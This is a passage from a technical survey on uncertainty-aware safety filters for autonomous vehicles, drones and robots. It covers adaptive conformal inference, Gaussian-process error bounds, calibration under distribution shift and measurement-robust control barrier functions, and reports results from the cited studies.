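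Those misses may be consecutive, and five in a row lower α(t) from 0.2 to zero in steps of 0.04. This takes half a second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m. When α(t) reaches zero, the set of plausible outcomes includes every outcome, so no finite margin is wide enough and ACoFi switches to its backup policy. Once α(t) is above zero and the record is long enough, the margin becomes finite again, at roughly the largest error on record.

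The step size determines how quickly this happens. For α = α(1) = 0.2:

| Step size λ | Misses in a row that open the set | Most misses allowed in 100 steps | Hits needed to get from 0 back to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50 | 61 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 21 | 4 |

Gibbs and Candès warn that a large step can make the margin swing between far too wide and far too narrow, though it seems better in every other respect. They use a step size of 0.005 for their own data.

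### Averages and single moments

ACI also pushes the miss rate *up* to the target when misses are rare. Suppose the car starts at α(1) = 0.2 and the margin holds for 60 steps on an easy road. α(t) climbs to 0.8, and the margin shrinks to the 20th percentile of past errors. If fog then begins, the margin can be too small for 20 steps in a row, or two seconds of driving, before the set opens. The miss rate over the 80 steps is then 25%, which is consistent with the guarantee.

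A margin that was infinite for four steps out of every five and zero on the fifth would have a miss rate of about 20%, but it would be useless for driving.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a coverage target of 90%. Their main plots show the four stocks on which a non-adaptive version failed most clearly, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of missing. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, or about two years. Coverage can average 90% over that long despite a bad week, which is a bigger problem for a car than for a forecaster because later good predictions can't undo a collision.

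The rule also requires feedback on whether each margin held. Share prices are public the next day, but a car's true distance to an obstacle may never be known. ACoFi compares its predicted safety value with the value that the same learned function computes after the next observation. The guarantee therefore covers how closely the function's predictions match its own later values, not actual collisions, and Huriot and colleagues call it soft rather than hard.

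### Counting severe misses more heavily

ACI reacts in the same way to an error that exceeds the margin by a centimetre and one that exceeds it by 30 m. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, change the update so that harmful misses count for more:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − err(t)(1 + βc(t))).

Here c(t) is the severity of the safety constraint violation at that step, from 0 for no violation to 1 for the worst possible one, and β is its weight. With β = 0, this is ordinary ACI.

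Their controller predicts a safety value for each action, such as the gap it would leave to an obstacle, and permits only actions whose predicted value is at least the current margin. A violation therefore requires a prediction error larger than the margin, so every violation is also a miss. In the long run, then, the share of steps with violations is at most α and the average cost is at most α/β. The proof assumes that a permitted action always exists, even when the margin is at its maximum. Wu and colleagues suggest that emergency braking or hovering can serve as that action, but a car already too close to an obstacle and moving too fast has no such action.

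They tested the method on four simulated systems where the task rewards leaving the safe region. In one of them, MountainCar, a car in a valley has limits on its speed and position but is rewarded for going fast. With α = 0.1 and β = 100, the car broke the limits in 5.98% of 10,000 steps under ordinary ACI and in 1.53% under the cost-aware version. The average cost fell from 0.0038 to 0.0008, just under the theoretical limit of 0.001, and the task score was about 7% worse. A typical violation had a cost of about 0.05, so it counted about six times as much as a harmless miss.

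Much of this gain seems to come from caution, which ordinary ACI can also provide. With α = 0.01, ordinary ACI had violations in 0.89% of steps and an average cost of 0.0002, and its task score was slightly better than the cost-aware version's with α = 0.1. All the MountainCar results use a single random seed, so small differences may not mean much. Cost-aware ACI does add a way to set a limit on the average cost directly. It may also recover faster. In one excerpt from a simulated oscillator whose dynamics changed suddenly, it had one violation, while ordinary ACI had ten.

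In either version, the margin widens only after a miss. If the first severe violation is a crash, a large correction to α(t) cannot prevent it.

### Several steps ahead

Ordinary ACI covers one prediction at a time, but a planner needs its margin to hold for the whole plan. If each step's margin fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step plan has a 65% chance of at least one failure. Calibrating on whole plans would solve this, but a plan's error can be measured only after the plan ends, and by then the software has started several more.

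The method of Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, keeps one threshold for each step of the horizon and uses the thresholds in rotation. With a ten-step horizon, plans 1, 11 and 21 share one threshold, and plans 2, 12 and 22 share the next. When plan 11 begins, plan 1 has just finished, so the software can check whether its threshold held and update it by

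q ← q + η(err − α),

where η is the step size. This moves the threshold itself instead of a quantile level, but the feedback works in the same way.

They apply it to a drone in gusty wind. The quantity they need to bound is the acceleration that the drone's model fails to predict, which the drone can't measure directly. It can measure its velocity, so the software compares the actual change in the drone's state over every part of the last horizon with the predicted change, and takes the largest gap. To turn this gap into an acceleration, they assume that the unmodelled part changes by at most L per second. An acceleration that peaks at *d* then takes at least d/L seconds to fade, and leaves a gap of at least d²/(2L). If the gap is at most q, the peak is at most √(2Lq). For example, with L = 2 m/s³ and q = 0.04 m/s, it is at most 0.4 m/s². (A second formula covers disturbances too large to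 fade within the horizon.)

In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly 9 m past three obstacles, two of which formed a narrow gap. The bound held 98.77% of the time, above the 90% target, and was tight enough for the drone to fly through the gap. When Cherenson and Panagou stopped the drone's neural network from adapting in flight, the bound widened and still held 94.0% of the time, but the drone could no longer get through. A bound from a disturbance observer, a more traditional estimator, held only 50% of the time, and the drone hit an obstacle.

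These results come from short flights. At the controller's 20 Hz rate, five seconds is 100 steps, and each of the ten thresholds was updated at most ten times. The theorem guarantees only the long-run average, and it assumes that L is correct and that a safe action always exists. The starting thresholds and the cautious conversion from gap to acceleration probably contributed a good deal to the high coverage in the simulation.

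### Gaussian-process bounds

A Gaussian process's standard deviation σ has the same unit as the quantity it predicts, and engineers often use two or three σ as the margin. But σ measures the spread of functions drawn at random from an assumed distribution, while a safety proof needs a bound that holds for the one function the system actually faces, such as the pattern of forces on a drone near the ground.

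Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derive one that software can compute from the recorded data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ b·σ(x) for all x at once, where

b = B + R √(log det(P + max(1, ρ²)I) + 2 log(1/δ)).

Here *f* is the real function, μ is the GP's prediction, and P and ρ are the same kernel matrix and assumed noise as in the formula for σ. R limits the actual noise (for Gaussian noise it can be the standard deviation). B is an upper limit on the norm of *f*. The norm increases with the function's height and with how much it wiggles relative to the kernel. With amplitude s = 1, a single bump of height 1 in the shape of the kernel has norm 1. A function made of a hundred such bumps, far apart, has norm 10 but is no taller.

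Unlike conformal prediction, this bound covers every point, including points far from the data, without assuming exchangeability, but only if the kernel, R and B are all right.

When its assumptions are right, the bound works well. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions and drew 10,000 sets of 50 noisy measurements from each. The factor b was between 4.2 and 4.9 for the most common kernel, depending on δ, and no function left its bound. They also applied the bound to a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force. The original controller had to assume this force could be anywhere between −7 and 7. A GP bound from 100 measurements was much tighter, which enlarged the set of states the controller could plan to use.

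The bound can fail if engineers assume a length scale that is too long. It remains valid if the assumed length scale is too short, because the kernel then allows for wigglier functions than the real one. With a true length scale of 0.2 and an assumed one of 0.5, the bound exceeded its guaranteed failure rate for 13 of the 50 test functions at δ = 0.0001. No failures appeared with another common way of generating the test functions, so a simulation without failures may only mean that the test functions were easy. In practice, engineers usually fit the length scale to the data, which the theorem does not cover.

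Fiedler and colleagues also derive a robust version that allows for a somewhat wrong kernel. In the repeated test, it contained every function but was about 95 units wide on average. A bound that wide is hardly useful for functions like the one they plot, whose norm of 2 keeps its values between −2 and 2.

B is even harder to choose. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) study SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a controller on a real machine. To avoid unsafe settings, it tries only those for which the GP's lower bound on performance stays above a safety limit. They ran it 10,000 times on one test function with norm 10 and a permitted failure probability of 1%. No run tried an unsafe setting with the correct B, but 1,338 did with B = 2.5, and 2,862 did with the popular shortcut of setting b = 2.

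They also tested the shortcut on 100 functions of norm 10, and the bound failed for 27% of data sets on average. They took measurements in only a quarter of the range on which they checked the bound, and σ was far too small for some of these functions away from the measurements.

Choosing a very large B can make the bounds so wide that SafeOpt gets stuck at its starting point. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, deriving B, the limit on the norm, from ordinary engineering knowledge is "at present not possible".

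Some newer methods estimate the norm from data instead. *PACSBO* (2024) does this separately for different regions, so the algorithm can explore less cautiously where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. But the machine has to make its first measurements before it has an estimate, and those have to be safe too. Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, avoid scaling σ. However, their global bounds limit the *expected* extremes of the function, so they again bound an average rather than a particular error.

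*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* takes the GP out of the safety argument. It assumes that the measurement noise never exceeds E and that the function changes by at most L per unit of distance. After measuring y at x′, one then knows that

f(x) ≥ y − E − L·|x − x′|.

Suppose a drone measures an unexpected upward force of 1 N at one height, with noise of at most 0.1 N, and the force can change by at most L = 2 N per metre. Half a metre away, the force is then at least −0.1 N. The GP still suggests what to try next, but a wrong length scale now slows exploration without making it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that L is also unknown and about as hard to estimate as the norm. That is fair if L has to be estimated from data. But L has a physical meaning, so an engineer who knows the machine can at least argue about whether 2 N per metre is plausible,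 which is much harder for a norm of 10.

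## How well the signals are calibrated when conditions change

Engineers measure three properties of an uncertainty signal, because different uses depend on different properties. Ranking is how well the score separates bad cases from good ones, which is all an alarm needs, and the usual measure is the AUROC. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true error lies within the stated margin, and it matters when a speed limit is set from that margin. Calibrated probability means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so answers given 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. A planner needs such probabilities to weigh risks against each other. All three properties tend to get worse as conditions move away from the calibration data, though not necessarily at the same time.

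### Good ranking with a bad margin

Suppose every familiar input has a score of 1 and an error of 0.1 m, and every unfamiliar input has a score of 2 and an error of 5 m. The AUROC is 1, and an alarm with its threshold at 1.5 would flag every unfamiliar input and no familiar ones. But calibration on the familiar inputs gives a ratio of 0.1 m per unit of score, so the margin for the unfamiliar inputs is 0.2 m, which is 25 times too small. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all would leave it unchanged but would double the margin for the unfamiliar inputs.

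Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues found the same separation in real networks (*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, 2026). They added uncertainty estimates to networks that locate people's joints in photographs, then rescaled the estimates to fit held-out data. For a small network, rescaling cut the mismatch between predicted and actual error sizes from 0.106 to 0.057, but the ranking score stayed at 0.935. For a larger network, rescaling roughly halved the mismatch but more than doubled the error in coverage, from 0.025 to 0.060. The rescaling assumed Gaussian errors, but the real errors included more very large ones than a Gaussian predicts. With a heavier-tailed distribution, the coverage error fell to 0.002.

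Good calibration doesn't imply good ranking. If a network is right 70% of the time and assigns every output a confidence of 70%, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which outputs to reject.

### Calibration fades as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, carried out an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under changing conditions. One of their measures was the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts N predictions into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

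ECE = Σ (n_s/N) |acc_s − conf_s|.

Here n_s is the number of predictions in bin *s*, acc_s is the share of them that are correct, and conf_s is their average confidence. A bin with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 60% has a gap of 0.3.

"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested methods for estimating uncertainty on two sets of photographs, applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method, including ensembles, as the distortion grew. The standard remedy at the time was temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data. It worked well on familiar images and under mild distortion, but its calibration error rose significantly under strong distortion. In a test on online advertising data with scrambled categories, it gave worse probabilities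 than no recalibration. Ensembles of ten networks performed best in most of the tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

Coverage declines in much the same way. In one experiment in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), an image classifier was calibrated on 1,000 clean photographs to output sets of labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. The sets included the right label for 87% of images with the weakest added noise and 50% of those with the strongest.

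### Straight roads, turning cars

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* includes a similar test on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving. The predictor estimated where another road user would be six seconds later by assuming constant speed and heading. Split conformal prediction then added a margin around the predicted position, targeting 90% coverage.

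Prediction errors were almost the same in Boston and Singapore, even though traffic in Singapore drives on the left. The 90th-percentile error was 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. Changing the manoeuvre mattered far more. A margin of 20.3 m, calibrated only on vehicles going straight, covered just 66.9% of turning vehicles. The effect of a shift therefore depends on how much it changes the predictor's errors, and a scene that looks very different to a person may be no harder to predict.

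Allowing for errors up to 8 m larger than in calibration raised coverage of turning vehicles to 92%, with a margin of 31 m, but someone had to choose the 8 m. The test is also harsh because it uses a constant-heading predictor, which is bound to miss turns that a trained network might anticipate, and because it applies the same margin to every vehicle. A margin scaled by an uncertainty score could have widened for turning vehicles if the score had risen enough.

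*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained predictor was substantially better calibrated than earlier methods on nuScenes, including in tests across locations. A change of location may be a harder test for a trained network than for the constant-heading rule, because the network can learn patterns specific to local roads.

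A six-second forecast can't be fully checked until six seconds have passed. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) avoids this wait by having the network forecast part of the motion that the car has already observed. The gradient of the forecasting error then serves as a score for how unusual the situation is. The score can rank situations early, but engineers would still have to convert it into a distance in metres.

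### High coverage, missed collisions

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that a monitor should predict danger directly, because many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, they changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting motions differed greatly from those in training, yet the controller kept the pole upright.

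Lin and colleagues' monitor uses a network to predict the next five time steps from the last five. From this prediction, it computes the smallest distance to any obstacle and subtracts a required minimum distance. It raises an alarm if the result is less than a margin set by ACI, with a target miss rate of 10%. To keep this margin from becoming too wide, they also reduce prediction errors through incremental learning. The software saves the sequences it predicted badly, sorts them into groups, and trains an additional predictor for each group. It then uses whichever predictor best matches the recent motion.

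The tests used a simulated race car whose controller and predictor had been trained with one other car on the track. The hardest test had up to five other cars, and a violation meant coming within 5.4 m of one of them. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, timeliness is how many steps of warning it gave, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Margin | Recall | Timeliness (maximum 5) | Precision |
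|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 4.16 | 0.71 |
| Split conformal | 0.90 | 4.52 | 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.77 | 4.08 | 0.71 |
| ACI | 0.97 | 4.88 | 0.54 |
| ACI with incremental learning | 0.98 | 4.93 | 0.59 |

The full method missed only 2% of violations, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Split conformal prediction covered just 64% of the errors, against a target of 90%. Robust conformal prediction, which widens the margin to allow for a limited shift, covered 39%. Although the shift was far larger than the method allows for, it is surprising that a method designed to add caution did worse than no margin at all, and this may not have been a fair test of it.

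In another test, a small simulated car drove around a square corridor using 21 laser beams, five of which were missing. Split conformal prediction covered 88% of the errors, close to the target, but the monitor predicted only 56% of violations, the same share as with ACI. The monitor probably missed so many because the predictor was accurate on the straights but poor at the corners, a pattern that Lin and colleagues illustrate with three beams missing. Average coverage can hide failures at the corners, where the car is most likely to hit a wall. Incremental learning raised the share of violations predicted to 94%, but precision fell from 0.92 to 0.76.

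The monitor received every obstacle's exact position, so these results leave out perception errors. The additional predictors were also trained on data collected in the new conditions, which a car would not have the first time it encountered heavy traffic.

### Runways in fog and noise

SCOD's near-perfect AUROC on runway images measured how well its score separated clear mornings from other conditions, not how well it separated correct estimates from wrong ones. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested the second kind of separation in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They trained a small network to draw a box around the runway in synthetic images, then tested it on 2,212 images of other runways. Under a strict standard for how closely the box had to match the runway, 20% of the outputs were wrong.

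One monitor rejected images whose brightness, colour saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training images. Another rejected detected boxes whose internal network features fell outside the range of correct training detections. Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images in several ways. The table shows how often each monitor rejected wrong and correct outputs.

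| Images | Wrong outputs | Image statistics: wrong / correct rejected | Internal features: wrong / correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added corruption | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject wrong and correct outputs at the same rate. The image-statistics monitor came close to this on uncorrupted images and in strong fog. It detected the fog very well but did little to predict which foggy images the network would get wrong. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice. That may be true over a year of flights, but an aircraft that arrives in fog could lose its camera guidance for most of the approach.

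The internal-features monitor was more selective on uncorrupted images. Under strong noise it was worse than random, rejecting 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones. One possible reason is that it checks only the boxes the network draws, so it may have nothing to check if the network misses the runway entirely. Someone choosing a threshold on clean images would not see this reversal.

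Combining monitors helped, but the combination also rejected many correct outputs. On the uncorrupted test images, these two monitors and a third, which checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended operating range, together rejected 48% of wrong outputs and 39% of correct ones.

Other runway systems need a covariance (an estimate of the size and direction of the error) rather than a decision to accept or reject. The landing system of Klushyn and colleagues locates points such as the runway corners, estimates the aircraft's position from them, and merges the result with other navigation sensors. If the covariance is too small, the system gives a bad camera estimate too much weight. The covariances describe errors of the kind found in the training data and were not designed to detect unfamiliar conditions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer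 Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports well-calibrated uncertainties of less than a pixel on runway images. It also adds a check adapted from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs. This is sensible because a covariance can be right for ordinary errors and far too small for a gross one. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, instead enlarge the runway box by a conformal margin, which again relies on exchangeability.

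### Robot arms and a black cup

Research on robot manipulation mostly measures how well a signal ranks failed runs above successful ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a test in which a robot arm had to put a cup in a box. The familiar cup was green, but the test used a black one, and the arm succeeded in 30 of 50 runs. The paper's method, which derives a score from small perturbations, had an AUROC of 0.862, the second highest in the comparison. Two scores based on uncertainty in the robot's actions reached 0.803 and 0.716. With so few runs, AUROCs like these have a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the difference between 0.862 and 0.803 could easily be chance.

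Every run had the same shift, so a detector that responded only to the cup's colour would have given them all the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. This makes the test more informative than one that compares green cups with black cups. *SentryVLA* (2026) tests without any deliberate shift, comparing 20 successful and 20 failed runs on each of six real tasks with the scene in its normal state.

*RAFAIL* (2026) argues that novelty scores flag harmless changes in the scene and miss small errors that matter, such as a slightly bad grip. Its detector focuses on task-relevant relationships between objects. On three real tasks, it reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would score 50%. The detector still gets about a quarter of cases wrong on this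 measure, which might be tolerable if an alarm only slows the arm, but less so if each alarm stops the task.

### Fifty imagined steps

World models pose a further problem because a safety layer may use them to predict many steps ahead. If each predicted step adds 10 cm of error in the same direction, the total error after 50 steps is 5 m, although no single step looks worse than the others. A signal that is well calibrated for one step can therefore be badly wrong about the whole sequence.

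Berger and colleagues, who saw imagined sequences drift back towards familiar states, also measured the errors that built up in those sequences. They used recurrent state space models, a common type of world model that carries a compressed memory of past images from step to step. The four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained five models per task, for a million steps each, and gave each model an ensemble of five predictors. From each model's data, they picked the ten states where the predictors disagreed least as familiar starting points and the ten where they disagreed most as unfamiliar ones.

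The model predicted ten 50-step sequences from each starting point. Berger and colleagues replayed the same actions in the simulator and measured the average distance between the predicted and true body positions. Each point on their curves is an average over 500 samples.

From familiar starting points, the position error grew as the sequence went on, while disagreement stayed low and steady. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement started higher but soon fell to the same level, although the error was still growing. Disagreement therefore distinguished the unfamiliar starting points only early in the sequence, and it did not track the accumulated error in either group. The results were similar whether the model's internal states were continuous or discrete.

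Disagreement may have fallen partly because of how the unfamiliar starting states were selected. They had the highest disagreement in the data, so almost any later state would have had less. But selection can't explain why, from familiar starting states, disagreement stayed flat as the error grew.

Berger and colleagues also compared imagined rewards with the simulator's real ones, using 1,000 random starting points per model. The models systematically predicted rewards that were too high. The drift towards familiar states may explain this, because training data from a successful policy contain many good outcomes. The experiment did not measure safety, but a similar bias in a safety filter would make dangerous plans look safer than they are.

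The problem largely went away when the model received a new image before each prediction. Its errors stayed low when it started from familiar points and shrank when it started from unfamiliar ones, and its reward predictions were accurate. A safety layer can therefore rely more on disagreement about the next step than on disagreement 50 steps into an imagined future. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not fix the problem with long sequences, because the cause may lie in how these models learn to compress their observations.

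## Tightening control barrier constraints

An error margin in metres still has to become a limit on braking or steering. Many adaptive filters do this with a control barrier function (CBF), a function *h* of the state that is nonnegative on the safe set and whose permitted rate of decrease limits the actions. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable choice is

h = d − v²/(2a),

the road that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on.

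### The barrier condition and the nearest permitted action

In the systems that engineers usually treat this way, the rate of change of *h* is F(x) + G(x)u, where *u* is the control. F is the rate with no control, and G is how strongly each control raises or lowers it. (Papers usually write them as L_f h and L_g h.) The barrier condition is

F(x) + G(x)u ≥ −κ(h(x)),

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Far from the edge of the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

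Suppose the car is 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, with *a* = 5 m/s² and κ(*h*) = 0.5*h* per second. Then *h* = 10 m. If the car brakes at *u* m/s², *h* changes at −10 + 2*u* metres per second, and the condition requires this rate to be at least −5. The permitted action set therefore runs from 2.5 m/s² to the 5 m/s² that the brakes can deliver.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

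minimise ½‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to F(x) + G(x)u ≥ −κ(h(x)).

If the main controller commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter passes the command unchanged. If the controller commands coasting, the filter replaces that command with braking at 2.5 m/s².

With two controls, such as speed and turning rate, each action is a point on a plane. The barrier condition divides the plane along a straight line, with the permitted actions on one side. A proposed action on the other side is replaced by the nearest point on the line.

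### What a perception error takes away

The condition uses the true state *x*, but the car has only an estimate x̂. If the obstacle may be 5 m closer than reported, *h* may be 5 m instead of 10, and the car must brake at at least 3.75 m/s². With an error margin of 10 m, only full braking satisfies the condition. With a margin of 12 m, the condition requires 5.5 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver, so the permitted action set is empty.

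An error in speed has a different effect, because the uncertainty it causes in the rate of change of *h* grows as the car brakes harder. Braking contributes v/a times the deceleration to that rate, so if the speed may be wrong by 1 m/s, the factor v/a may be wrong by 0.2. This makes the rate of change of *h* uncertain by 0.5 m/s at 2.5 m/s² of braking and by 1 m/s at 5 m/s².

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, turn these two effects into a general rule. They write the barrier condition as c(x, u) ≥ 0, where

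c(x, u) = F(x) + G(x)u + κ(h(x)).

Let L_F, L_G and L_κ be the most that F, G and κ(h) can change per unit change in the state (their Lipschitz constants). Then, for the same action *u*,

|c(x, u) − c(x̂, u)| ≤ (L_F + L_κ + L_G‖u‖) · ‖x − x̂‖.

If the perception error is at most ε, the true value c(x, u) is therefore no lower than c(x̂, u) − ε(L_F + L_κ + L_G‖u‖). It is enough to keep this lower bound nonnegative, which gives the measurement-robust condition:

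F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − ε(L_F + L_κ) − εL_G‖u‖ ≥ −κ(h(x̂)).

On the plane of actions, the fixed term moves the boundary line further into the permitted region. The term proportional to ‖u‖ bends the line into a hyperbola, so strong actions remain permitted only if they point in roughly the most helpful direction. If ε grows until εL_G exceeds ‖G‖, strong actions are no longer permitted in any direction. The permitted set is then an ellipse of gentle actions or, if doing nothing is already too risky, empty.

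A permitted action therefore exists if

ε < max{ ‖G(x̂)‖/L_G , (F(x̂) + κ(h(x̂)))/(L_F + L_κ) }.

The first quantity is large where the controls have a strong and predictable effect, and the second is large where the system would be safe without any control. Dean and colleagues use a version of this limit to plan data collection, taking more training images from states where the tolerable error is small. But the formula puts no limit on the strength of the controls. For the braking car with an error only in distance, L_G is zero, so the formula would allow any error, whereas the real brakes reach their limit at 10 m.

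Dean and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated Segway, which has to keep its pitch angle within limits. A regression method without a neural network learned to estimate the pitch from 800 labelled camera images. From the same starting point, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter, with ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound. Dean and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the slopes between neighbouring grid points, a method that can easily underestimate the true constants but never overestimate them.

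Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, point out that a barrier function that works with perfect perception may have no measurement-robust version, especially when errors are large. One alternative, requiring an action that is safe for every state the estimate allows, fails when an obstacle is nearly dead ahead, because steering left is correct for some of those states and wrong for others. As a compromise, they take the worst case for F and κ(h) but evaluate G only at the estimate. After choosing an action, the software can check whether the remaining uncertainty about G could make it unsafe. In simulation, this filter avoided collisions where other robust filters allowed them or were too cautious.

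A large margin can also make the ride worse. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) finds that very large robustness terms make the control commands swing drastically when the estimated state changes slightly.

### Scaling the margin with an uncertainty signal

The filter of Yun and Azizan, ATOM-CBF, keeps Dean and colleagues' condition and replaces the fixed ε with

ε(y) = ‖φ · Unc(y)‖.

Unc(y) is the uncertainty score, and φ holds the largest ratio of error to score in the filtered calibration data for each part of the state. In the race car test, the state was the distance *d* to the obstacle and the angle θ between the car's heading and the obstacle's centre. The car is a simulated F1Tenth, a small research vehicle with a laser scanner, and its main controller drove straight for a goal behind the obstacle. The barrier function was

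h = |θ| − arcsin(r/d),

which is how far to the side of the obstacle's edge the car is pointing. The filter received the obstacle's radius *r* as a known value. With the constants that Yun and Azizan list, the condition is

G(x̂)u − ε(4 + 0.4‖u‖) ≥ −4h(x̂).

On familiar round obstacles, the ordinary filter got the car to its goal in every run. The results on unfamiliar shapes, from 1,000 runs per filter, follow. "Kept within" gives the outlier filter's width in standard deviations (σ) of the score around its mean.

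| Filter | Kept within | Reached goal | Deadlocked | Collided | Distance errors covered | Angle errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no margin | – | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – | – |
| Adaptive, SCOD | 1σ | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.58% | 54.35% |
| Adaptive, SCOD | 2σ | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0% | 24.51% | 51.68% |
| Adaptive, SCOD | 4σ | 90.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 26.81% | 56.48% |
| Adaptive, SCOD | 5σ | 28.3% | 71.7% | 0% | 57.25% | 79.75% |
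| Adaptive, ensemble | 1σ | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.27% | 99.99% |

The ensemble had a higher AUROC than SCOD, 0.997 against 0.956, but also a larger margin. On familiar data, the average ε is similar for both signals, about 0.18 for SCOD and 0.20 for the ensemble (in a mixture of metres and radians). On the unfamiliar shapes, SCOD's average rises to about 0.44, while the ensemble's score rises tenfold, which gives an ε of about 2.

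If the car stands still and turns away from the obstacle at its top rate of 1.5 radians per second, it satisfies the condition only when *h* is at least 1.15ε − 0.375. With SCOD's average margin, the car must already be pointing about 7° to the side of the obstacle's edge. With the ensemble's average margin, it must be pointing about 110° to the side, with the obstacle behind it.

The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with a colour camera. Its perception network was trained on high-contrast scenes with a sphere, while the test scenes showed a cube in washed-out light that imitated dense fog. The main controller was set to drive the robot at the obstacle. In familiar scenes, the robot collided in 2% of runs with the ordinary filter. In the fog, it collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with either adaptive version. The robot had no goal to reach in this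 test, so it could have avoided every collision by stopping.

The true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3% in the conditions with no collisions in 1,000 runs, and 3% in those with none in 100 runs. The experiments also didn't compare the adaptive filter with one that had a fixed margin. A constant ε of 0.44 might have protected the race car from the unfamiliar shapes equally well, though it would have made the car needlessly cautious around familiar ones.

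### No collisions with a margin that was usually too small

With SCOD, the true distance was within the stated margin at only 20.58% of time steps, and the true angle at 54.35%. Yun and Azizan say that high coverage was not their goal. But the safety proof assumes that the total error never exceeds ε, and this assumption failed most of the time, so the proof can't explain why the car didn't collide.

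A better explanation is that the barrier function *h* changes little with distance. For an obstacle with a radius of 1 m, reporting a distance of 6 m instead of 5 m changes *h* by only 0.034 radians, but the filter treats a metre of distance error as if it could matter as much as a radian of angle error. With ε = 0.44, it therefore keeps 0.44 radians in reserve, about 13 times what this error requires, even though the 1 m error exceeds the stated distance margin of 0.39 m. Coverage also counts errors in both directions, although an obstacle that is further away than reported does no harm.

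Neither explanation would apply to the braking car, where every metre of error beyond the margin leaves the car a metre short of the distance it needs to stop. Angle errors could also be much more serious for the race car, because the filter would steer towards the obstacle if the estimate put it on the wrong side. The collision count therefore depends on the margin, the barrier function and the scenario together, so the same margin may not give the same result on another vehicle.

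The width of the outlier filter strongly affected progress. At 1σ, the filter removed 5,924 of the 40,000 calibration cases, and the car deadlocked in 3.9% of runs. The deadlock rate was 7.5% at 2σ and 9.7% at 4σ, but this difference is probably chance, since the ratios in φ are almost identical. At 5σ, the largest ratio for distance more than doubled and the deadlock rate rose to 71.7%.

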